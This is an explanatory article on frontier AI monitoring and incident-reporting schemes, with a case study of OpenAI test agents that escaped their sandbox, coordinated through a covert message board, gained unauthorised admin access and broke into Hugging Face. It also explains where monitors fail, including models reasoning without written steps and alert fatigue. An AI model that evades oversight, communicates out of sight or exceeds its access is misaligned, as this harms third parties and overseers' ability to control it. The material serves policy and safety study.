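# Industry frameworks for monitoring frontier AI models and reporting safety concerns

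## What the schemes are and where they came from

Frameworks for monitoring frontier AI models and reporting safety concerns set out how companies that build the most capable AI systems watch those systems for danger and tell others what they find. Some are pledges to a government, others are agreements among competitors, and a few are laws. Companies and governments have drawn up nearly all of them since July 2023. Many date from the months after July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

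### Frontier models and who knows about them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, but the exact boundary differs between documents. When seven companies made pledges to the US government in July 2023, their promises about particular models covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). This excluded GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other systems then in use. Four of the companies founded the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit industry body, in the same month, and used nearly the same test in their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*. Ten months later, at a summit in Seoul, a larger group of companies accepted a wider definition. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI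 Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) cover models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, whereas the 2023 wording excluded a new model that only matched the leading one. Laws often use the amount of computing power used in training instead, which a company can calculate before anyone knows what the model can do.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, often before or without public release. In 2023 the companies promised public reports only on significant public releases, so a developer could use a powerful model internally for months without having to report on it. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. This commitment covers earlier stages of development, but it doesn't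 require companies to share their assessments with outsiders.

Most of what anyone knows about a frontier model's dangers starts as the developer's private knowledge. Its staff see test results from unreleased versions, logs of what the model did on the company's own machines, and the ways users have tried to get around its safeguards. Rivals see only the finished product, and regulators see that plus whatever the company chooses or is legally required to hand over. In 2024, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quoted Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto as saying that the public and government leaders "lack visibility" into the risks. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was still making much the same point in October 2026. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier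 AI safety* (2026) reports that he told other leaders that present knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, even though businesses and governments now use them.

Developers hold most, but not all, of the information about AI failures. Wong added that users also encounter serious failures and near misses. Government testers find problems too. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

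Competing developers build their models in broadly similar ways, so a method that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. Ordinary software security has a routine for sharing warnings about flaws, in which the finder publishes a numbered notice and the maker issues a patch. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued, in Muncaster's report, that this routine does not fit AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Their failures are often behavioural, with nothing to patch. He expected reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because nobody publishes cases in which an agent probed a boundary and failed to get through.

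A company that holds such a warning has reasons to withhold it. Disclosure brings the company embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while much of the benefit goes to its rivals. Every scheme described here is meant to change these incentives, by protecting those who disclose or by requiring them to.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

In its issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026), the Frontier Model Forum distinguished the three terms in the title, which people in the field often use interchangeably. It argued that a scheme built for one of these jobs does the others badly, and compared the three along four dimensions.

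| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous, ahead of any particular event | After an incident, by a deadline | Immediate, once someone has spotted the incident |
| Direction | Back and forth among the participants | One way, usually from company to authority | Varies with the case |
| Purpose | Learning together and preventing harm | Keeping an authority aware and able to oversee | Containing the damage and repairing it |
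| Actors | Companies, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies, which receive companies' reports | The company's own teams and the parties affected |

Early in its work, the Frontier Model Forum helped member firms share information without a disaster prompting it. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards, the Forum helped notify researchers at other member firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

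Suppose thieves copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run it. An incident report is a formal notice of the theft, sent to a government office by a fixed date. Anthropic has proposed a 15-day window for reporting such thefts, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Incident response is the work the company's security staff do in the meantime to shut the intruders out, bring in forensic consultants to find out how they got in, and close the gap. A company can do either one well and the other badly. The Forum warns legislators not to assume that a duty to report makes a company able to respond.

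Reporting differs from sharing in that a defined event triggers it. A company that informally briefs an official about a worrying test result is sharing, whereas a formal report is still a report even if no law requires it. The Forum wants lawmakers to define triggers narrowly, with input from the companies that will have to report. It would leave precursor events, meaning near misses and warning signs that did no serious harm, mainly to voluntary channels. It also wants lawmakers to ensure that sharing a finding with other companies does not by itself trigger a duty to report.

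There is a good argument for this. Companies that fear a penalty for every oddity they report will report fewer, and an office that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss a serious one. But the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and their preferred arrangement lets each developer decide which near misses to disclose. The Forum stated in slides of the same title, for a 14 May workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting".

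### From the first pledges to the first laws

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House on 21 July 2023. The White House's fact sheet for the day, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said they would share information on managing AI risks across the industry and with governments, civil society and academia. The full text of the commitments is softer, as the companies undertook to "work toward information sharing" with one another and with governments on trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to bypass safeguards. The only definite step they promised was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards. The text said such a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of warnings, but no clause obliged a member to send one. The commitments did not list events to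 report, set a deadline or name an office to receive reports.

Two other commitments concerned reporting in a looser sense. The companies would offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who found weaknesses in their systems and disclosed them responsibly. They would also publish reports on the capabilities and limits of significant new releases, including the safety tests they had run. All the commitments were to last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed up that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

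Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum five days after the July meeting. Its mandate included "trusted, secure mechanisms" for passing safety information among companies, governments and others. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research centre GovAI, noted that three of the seven signatories, Amazon, Meta and Inflection, were missing. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The analysis also suggested that the White House's endorsement might ease a worry among researchers that antitrust law would limit cooperation on safety.

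Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The UK government had added more organisations to the list by February 2025. The commitment on sharing information between companies only repeated the 2023 phrase about working toward it. As a new commitment, each company agreed to publish a safety framework that sets capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability fixed in advance) and explains what it will do when a model reaches one. The companies promised to be open with the public about how they applied these frameworks, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share details too sensitive to publish with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

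The pledge set out in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' text was the first of the pledges to describe a confidential channel for telling government what a company withholds from the public. It was also easy to satisfy, because companies set their own thresholds and the text does not require them to report crossing one within a given time. Signatories must explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none did.

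Arranging for competitors to share information took longer than the 2023 announcements suggested. The Forum announced in March 2025, twenty months after its launch, that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Its staff had spent much of the preceding year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. About a year after that announcement, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged material including collections of jailbreaks, and that the Forum intended to try voluntary sharing with other frontier developers.

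The first American laws on the subject made reporting mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report what it calls "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Companies differ in their support for such requirements. Pielemeier and colleagues found that OpenAI wants every state law to require incident reports, a public safety framework and independent audits, while Meta's main policy statement contains little or nothing on transparency reporting.

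### The proposals that followed July 2026

The summer's incidents exposed a gap in these arrangements, because the Forum's agreement applied only to its members and state law covered only the events it defined. On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Organisations would report security incidents and near misses in confidence and promptly notify anyone affected, and the exchange could turn the lessons into tests and guidance for general use. It aims to help organisations learn from each other, without blame or enforcement. That month OpenAI joined more than 130 companies in a separate call for a coordinated response, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking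 and disclosing cases of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, and published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

Wong's proposal of 28 October covers the same near misses, but under his pilot interested countries would agree on categories of incident, then collect and exchange the information securely. He compared this with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and noted that many near misses in AI don't have to be reported under existing rules. Under the Forum's scheme, developers would discuss a precursor event mainly among themselves and with others they choose to tell. SAFE would open that discussion to a much wider industry, and Wong's pilot would also inform governments.

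In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for reporting safety incidents, among other things, but *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that its founders have not set out what enforcement powers it would have.

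The federal government has also favoured voluntary arrangements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 led to a framework for vetting frontier models before release. The White House showed the framework to the companies in August but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In a letter of 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked for its publication (ARI, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. "Super intelligence" in the accord means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord centres on internal controls and independent audits, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.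 In December the signatories accepted deadlines for the first steps, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Membership of these schemes only partly overlaps. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. Nvidia and xAI signed the accord but were not Forum members in May 2026. The list below gives the main schemes in order of date.

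| Scheme | Date | Parties | Voluntary or binding | What is passed on | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | Seven companies; eight more in September 2023 | Voluntary | Safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to get round safeguards; reports on new releases | Other companies and governments; the public for release reports |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Voluntary | Safety frameworks and how companies apply them; sensitive detail in confidence | The public; home governments and other trusted actors |
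| FMF sharing agreement | March 2025 | FMF members (six in May 2026) | Voluntary | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Other members |
| State laws | January 2026 (California); January 2027 (New York, Illinois) | Large frontier developers | Binding | Critical safety incidents | State authorities |
| Federal framework for vetting models | Executive order of June 2026 | US government and companies that choose to take part | Voluntary; text secret | Access to models before release | Federal government |
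| SAFE | Proposal of August 2026 | More than 120 organisations | Voluntary | Security incidents and near misses | The exchange, in confidence; affected organisations; general guidance for all |
| OpenAI's misalignment framework | September 2026 | OpenAI | Voluntary | Cases of model misalignment | The public |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Plan of September 2026 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Self-regulation; powers undecided | Safety incidents, under standards still to come | Undecided |
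| White House accord | September 2026; deadlines added in December | Six companies | Voluntary | Compliance with internal safety controls | An independent committee of each company's board |
| Singapore's reporting pilot | Proposal of October 2026 | Interested countries and other parties | Voluntary | Serious incidents and emerging risks, in agreed categories | Participating countries |

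## How companies watch their own models

A company can report only what it notices, so every reporting scheme depends on the developer's own monitoring. Monitoring means keeping records of what a model does and having people or software read them for signs of danger. According to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), effective monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorised actions and unapproved strategies.

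Frontier models produce far more text than staff could read, so companies use other AI models to read most of it. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written for the testing organisation Apollo Research, says these AI monitors are now "the main oversight" of agents working inside the companies. Developers often build the monitors from their own internal models.

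### What companies record

Companies' monitoring records cover how customers use released models, what agents do inside the company, training runs, and evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.

The main worry with customers is misuse. Anthropic runs classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to block help with biological weapons. A classifier protects only the traffic it is connected to. Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

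Internal agents can do more direct damage, because staff give them access to code and computing clusters. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic listed several layers of oversight for them. Employees might notice odd behaviour during ordinary work. Software reviewed past use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and other systems checked proposed code changes and watched for security breaches. These layers still had gaps a year later. According to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company's August 2026 risk report included a case of unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources and no monitoring.

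Models need monitoring even while they are still in training. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Many of these tasks involve running code or using other tools, so an unfinished model can already act on real computers. The model that drove July's break-in at the AI company Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

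Before the break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored internal deployment and RL training of its frontier models, the work it considered riskiest. It acknowledged on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, criticised this, saying that keeping close tabs on agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring, especially at the frontier", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

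Evaluations can themselves be risky because testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the Claude models in three incidents the company disclosed in July were running without cyber safeguards for this reason, and that a misconfiguration in an outside firm's test environment let them reach the internet. The earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, concluded that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be too strong, but the transcripts existed for months before anyone searched them for this kind of failure.

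OpenAI has since widened its coverage. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tools. For its flagship, Astra, which is more powerful than Sol, it requires monitoring whenever anyone runs the model with tools, for any purpose. OpenAI did not publish how much activity the monitors actually cover. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a different emphasis for each stage of a model's life: sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) during research, close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment once customers have the model.

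### What reads the records

OpenAI's first monitoring step is an activation probe. As a model produces each token (a word or part of a word), it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small detector trained to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany, for example, an attempted break-in. OpenAI runs probes on every token, which takes little extra computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

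When a probe flags a case, slower and more expensive reviews follow. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the sequence: a model reviews the case, an agent investigates it, a further automated investigation follows, and then people respond. The automated investigators examine the tools the monitored agent used, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. In August OpenAI estimated that all this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot by type of work.

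Chain-of-thought monitoring means reading the model's reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and a monitor can search this text for an intention to misbehave, sometimes before the model has done anything. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from competing companies, including Bowen Baker of OpenAI, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik of Anthropic, recommended using the method alongside other safeguards, since it misses some misbehaviour.

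Ordinary security tools log network connections, account access and data transfers, so they can reveal a break-in even when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of one. OpenAI said in August that it was still improving its ability to collect and monitor these logs.

Google DeepMind also works with probes. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, discusses DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks and a similar system from Anthropic, and concludes that probes are now a practical part of deployed safety systems. In the cyberattack work, however, existing jailbreaks succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method tested. Both systems address misuse by people, so their results are limited evidence of how well probes would catch a model that misbehaves unprompted. Google DeepMind appears not to have published response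 times or coverage figures for its internal agents, which makes its practice hard to compare with OpenAI's.

Anthropic has been developing tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable text. On 3 December its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, reported that the company runs monitors based on such tools on live systems. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they can only supplement the monitors that read a model's words and actions.

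### From an alert to a stopped run

OpenAI ranks its alerts by severity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it issues a highest-priority alert and pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible default because staff don't have to prove that something has gone wrong before they stop a run.

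OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If both periods run their full length, an hour passes between detection and the pause, which is long enough for an agent to do a great deal. Detection may also come well after the behaviour began. OpenAI gave no figures in August for how often it met the target.

The company paused much more work that summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped using frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also halted RL training on its latest models intended for release. That pause lasted two weeks, while staff strengthened the research environments, tested them with simulated attacks and extended the monitoring. On 18 August, its largest planned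 RL run and a significant amount of work on Astra were still on hold.

OpenAI paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, which Fortune reported it had never done before. The company attributed the pauses to the incident, rapid progress in its research, and preliminary test evidence that Astra had reached the "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the cybersecurity finding on 1 September. The pauses show that OpenAI was willing to accept delay and expense, but they provide little evidence about the paging procedure, because the company did not attribute them to an alert that staff had failed to clear in half an hour.

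After a run is paused, staff may find an incident, or only a badly designed test or a harmless oddity. OpenAI's August account makes on-call teams responsible for pausing a run but does not identify who decides whether an event counts as an incident. Whoever decides works for the company that disclosure would embarrass. OpenAI's September framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covers disclosure.

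### Why most alerts are false

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents complete 10 million runs, 100 of which involve serious misbehaviour. The company's monitor catches 90% of the serious runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other runs.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other runs | about 10,000 | about 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| All runs | about 10,090 | about 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

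Only 90 of the roughly 10,090 alerts are real, or about 0.9%, even though the monitor wrongly flags just one harmless run in a thousand. Harmless runs outnumber serious ones by almost 100,000 to one, so even this low error rate produces thousands of false alarms. Catching more of the serious runs would hardly change the proportion, since fewer than 1% of alerts would be real even if the monitor found all 100. For half of the alerts to be real, the company would have to reduce wrong flags to about nine per million harmless runs.

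If one person needs 30 minutes to check an alert, 10,090 alerts take about 5,000 hours. If the company's 10 million runs all happened in one day, it would need about 630 people working eight-hour shifts to check that day's alerts. If the runs were spread over a month, about 30 full-time staff could manage. They would spend 99% of their time on false alarms, and someone who has dismissed a hundred in a row may well dismiss the next alert out of habit.

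Automated reviewers that screen the first monitor's alerts before staff see them can reduce this load. If a reviewer passes on 95% of the real alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones, the staff receive about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones, which they can check in under 100 hours. But the company then misses four or five serious runs in addition to the ten that the first monitor missed. The reviewer will also dismiss far fewer false alarms if the same harmless behaviour triggers both it and the monitor.

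A rule that companies must report every alert would send the authorities about 10,000 false alarms and no report of the ten serious runs that the monitor missed. It would also give companies a reason to make their monitors less sensitive, since that would be the easiest way to file fewer reports. Lawmakers could instead require a report only once staff have confirmed a serious event. But companies would then have a reason to investigate slowly, so the rule would also need a deadline for the investigation. The Frontier Model Forum's case for narrow triggers is convincing for raw alerts but weaker for near misses that staff have confirmed, because there should be far fewer of those.

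### How far companies can rely on their monitors

Nobody outside a company can tell whether its monitor catches 90% of serious runs or 30%, and the company itself may not know. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat the monitors (OpenAI). These checks help, but real misses are very hard to find. In the illustration, almost 10 million runs raised no alert and ten of them were serious, so a random check of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including even one. A company therefore has to estimate its catch rate largely from past and staged cases, which may not resemble a new kind of misbehaviour.

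Published claims about testing can also be broader than the tests. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after publishing it in April, to make clear that testers had attacked only one key component of its monitoring system. In its September assessment of the summer's incidents, Anthropic also admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour. OpenAI uses monitoring, fixed tests and adversarial audits to measure how well its models are aligned, and acknowledges that each method has shortcomings (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

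monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that developers should have to support specific claims about their monitors with evidence. The monitors should run wherever the company uses agents, and they should be able to detect an agent that has gone rogue. The company should also be able to trust the monitors themselves. This last point is easy to overlook. If a developer builds a monitor from the same model that it is watching, the two may share blind spots, and a flaw in the model's aims could affect both.

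Monitoring is also getting harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight was likely to change, and warned that its foundations would probably erode without intervention. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in tests of new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

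One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning to solve a hard problem. A chain-of-thought monitor cannot read steps that the model doesn't write. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models solved this way would take such a student only about six minutes. Both figures come from a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), and estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model spent on them.

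Lindsey reports that, in the developers' own tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released Astra in September. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says that AI models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor.

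Better pretraining may be one cause. Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, and a model that learns more from it may be able to do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If so, the problem is hard to fix, because better pretraining is one of the main ways developers make models more capable, and they are unlikely to give it up to keep the reasoning visible.

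Some causes are easier to control. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points to recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces the next word. This lets the model do more reasoning without writing it down. Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the harm to monitoring so far is minimal. The commentary's greater concern is that rivals will decide OpenAI has already given up on readable reasoning and give it up themselves.

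Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a developer rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model may learn to write what scores well rather than how it reached its answer. thezvi notes that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to this pressure "quite a lot". The Frontier Model Forum suggests that a developer might reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. It allows exceptions, since grading the reasoning step by step might improve safety in other ways.

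UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, but in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse without intervention. It also finds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. Developers will have to rely more on probes and security logs, and a developer that promises to report what its monitors find may have less to report even if its models behave no better.

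## A case from first sign to disclosure

A monitor's warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the run. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their sealed-off environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the behaviour behind the break-in more than six weeks earlier. The alert that led OpenAI to discover its own role came six days after the break-in ended, when Hugging Face had already stopped the intruders and told the public.

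### Six weeks of warnings

Many copies of the models ran at once as agents, and each agent was supposed to work alone. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the trouble began in training. On 12 May an agent left a note for others on an internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May agents had also reached the internet in ways that OpenAI had not allowed. At about that time, an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access. OpenAI did not name the team in its report or explain whom the team told.

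On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. They saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before, but responders did not find evidence of this until 5 July.

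The on-call staff had enough information to ask why the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure rather than the test's targets. They may understandably have mistaken the attack traffic for a normal part of the test, since ExploitGym is designed to make models attack software.

The agents kept going for another week, until their activity overloaded the service and it failed late on 4 July. The next day OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the software to its maker, JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

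OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for detection and response on 5 July did not know that the message board existed and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it about 40 days earlier. In a post accompanying the technical report, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledged that weak escalation had contributed to the incident.

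JFrog, by contrast, heard about the flaw within a day, because security teams have a routine for software flaws, but nobody had one for agents that had started working together without permission. OpenAI therefore repaired the service and restarted the tests without dealing with the behaviour that had brought it down. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, but on 8 July, about a day after the restart, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new one.

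### The break-in and the search for its source

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July and kept their access until Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July. OpenAI's automated monitors were not reading the agents' reasoning during these tests. The company has since said that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This claim needs some caution because OpenAI used what it learned from its investigation to make the monitors better at catching this type of behaviour. Even if the claim is right, the monitors would only have added another warning, and staff had already set one aside two weeks before the break-in.

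Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company's AI-assisted monitoring had caught the attack and that an autonomous system of agents had carried it out. The company had reported the incident to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The investigators then used an openly available model on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

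On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. This was probably the best chance to connect the breach to OpenAI's own security test early. Hugging Face had described a swarm of agents that worked from short-lived sandboxes and seemed to use a security-research tool. Twelve days before, OpenAI had shut down a service that agents in its test had taken over. OpenAI did not mention any attempt at that point to compare the two incidents.

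At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool raised the alert that finally led to a response. It had detected unusual use of credentials by agents that had attacked OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later, compared with the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows after a page. In the meantime, the agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI acknowledged that this activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, so it is hard to say when the company would have discovered that attack if the agents had left its own network alone.

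The rest took a day. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's package service. Each company had part of the evidence, and they could put it together only after they discussed the incident with each other.

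| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices odd activity (about 26 May) | Break-in begins (11 July) | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue (27 June) | Break-in begins (11 July) | 14 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident (5 July) | Tests resume (7 July) | 2 days |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | Hugging Face cuts off access (13 July) | 2 days |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 8 days |
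| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | OpenAI makes the link and tells Hugging Face (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI makes the link (20 July) | OpenAI's public notice (21 July) | 1 day |
| OpenAI's public notice (21 July) | Technical report (26 August) | 36 days |

OpenAI went public within about a day of learning that its models were responsible, so a reporting deadline that starts when a company confirms an incident would hardly have sped up disclosure. The delay came in the 55 days between the first sighting and the confirmation. Only a duty to escalate or report precursor events could have shortened that period, and the Frontier Model Forum would leave such events mainly to voluntary channels.

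### What OpenAI disclosed, and when

In its first notice, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed "pre-release model" and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The notice did not mention the sighting in May, the decision of 27 June or the incident of 5 July.

Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, and that OpenAI had not explained how the two models worked together or how its internal controls might have failed. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, wanted a detailed transcript. Delangue of Hugging Face asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence and to release details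 of the hack for the industry to study.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cited a Reuters report whose sources said that OpenAI did not know of the attack until after Hugging Face had contained it. This seems to contradict the first notice, but OpenAI's later timeline is consistent with both, because its security team found the activity without being told, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

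OpenAI corrected and extended its account in stages. On 28 July it said the unnamed model was an internal research prototype and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. OpenAI first publicly described the message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

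The 37-page technical report of 26 August records the decision to let the June run continue. It says early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the blog post of the same day says they "should have". The blogger thezvi (2026) complained in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI had reflected little on its decisions and safety culture. The complaint is fair with regard to the warnings, because OpenAI gave the date of each one but didn't explain why people let the work continue. Another company would need that explanation to avoid the same mistake.

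### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also let two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day that OpenAI published its own. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

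They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, and a copy of the main message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and they had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems.

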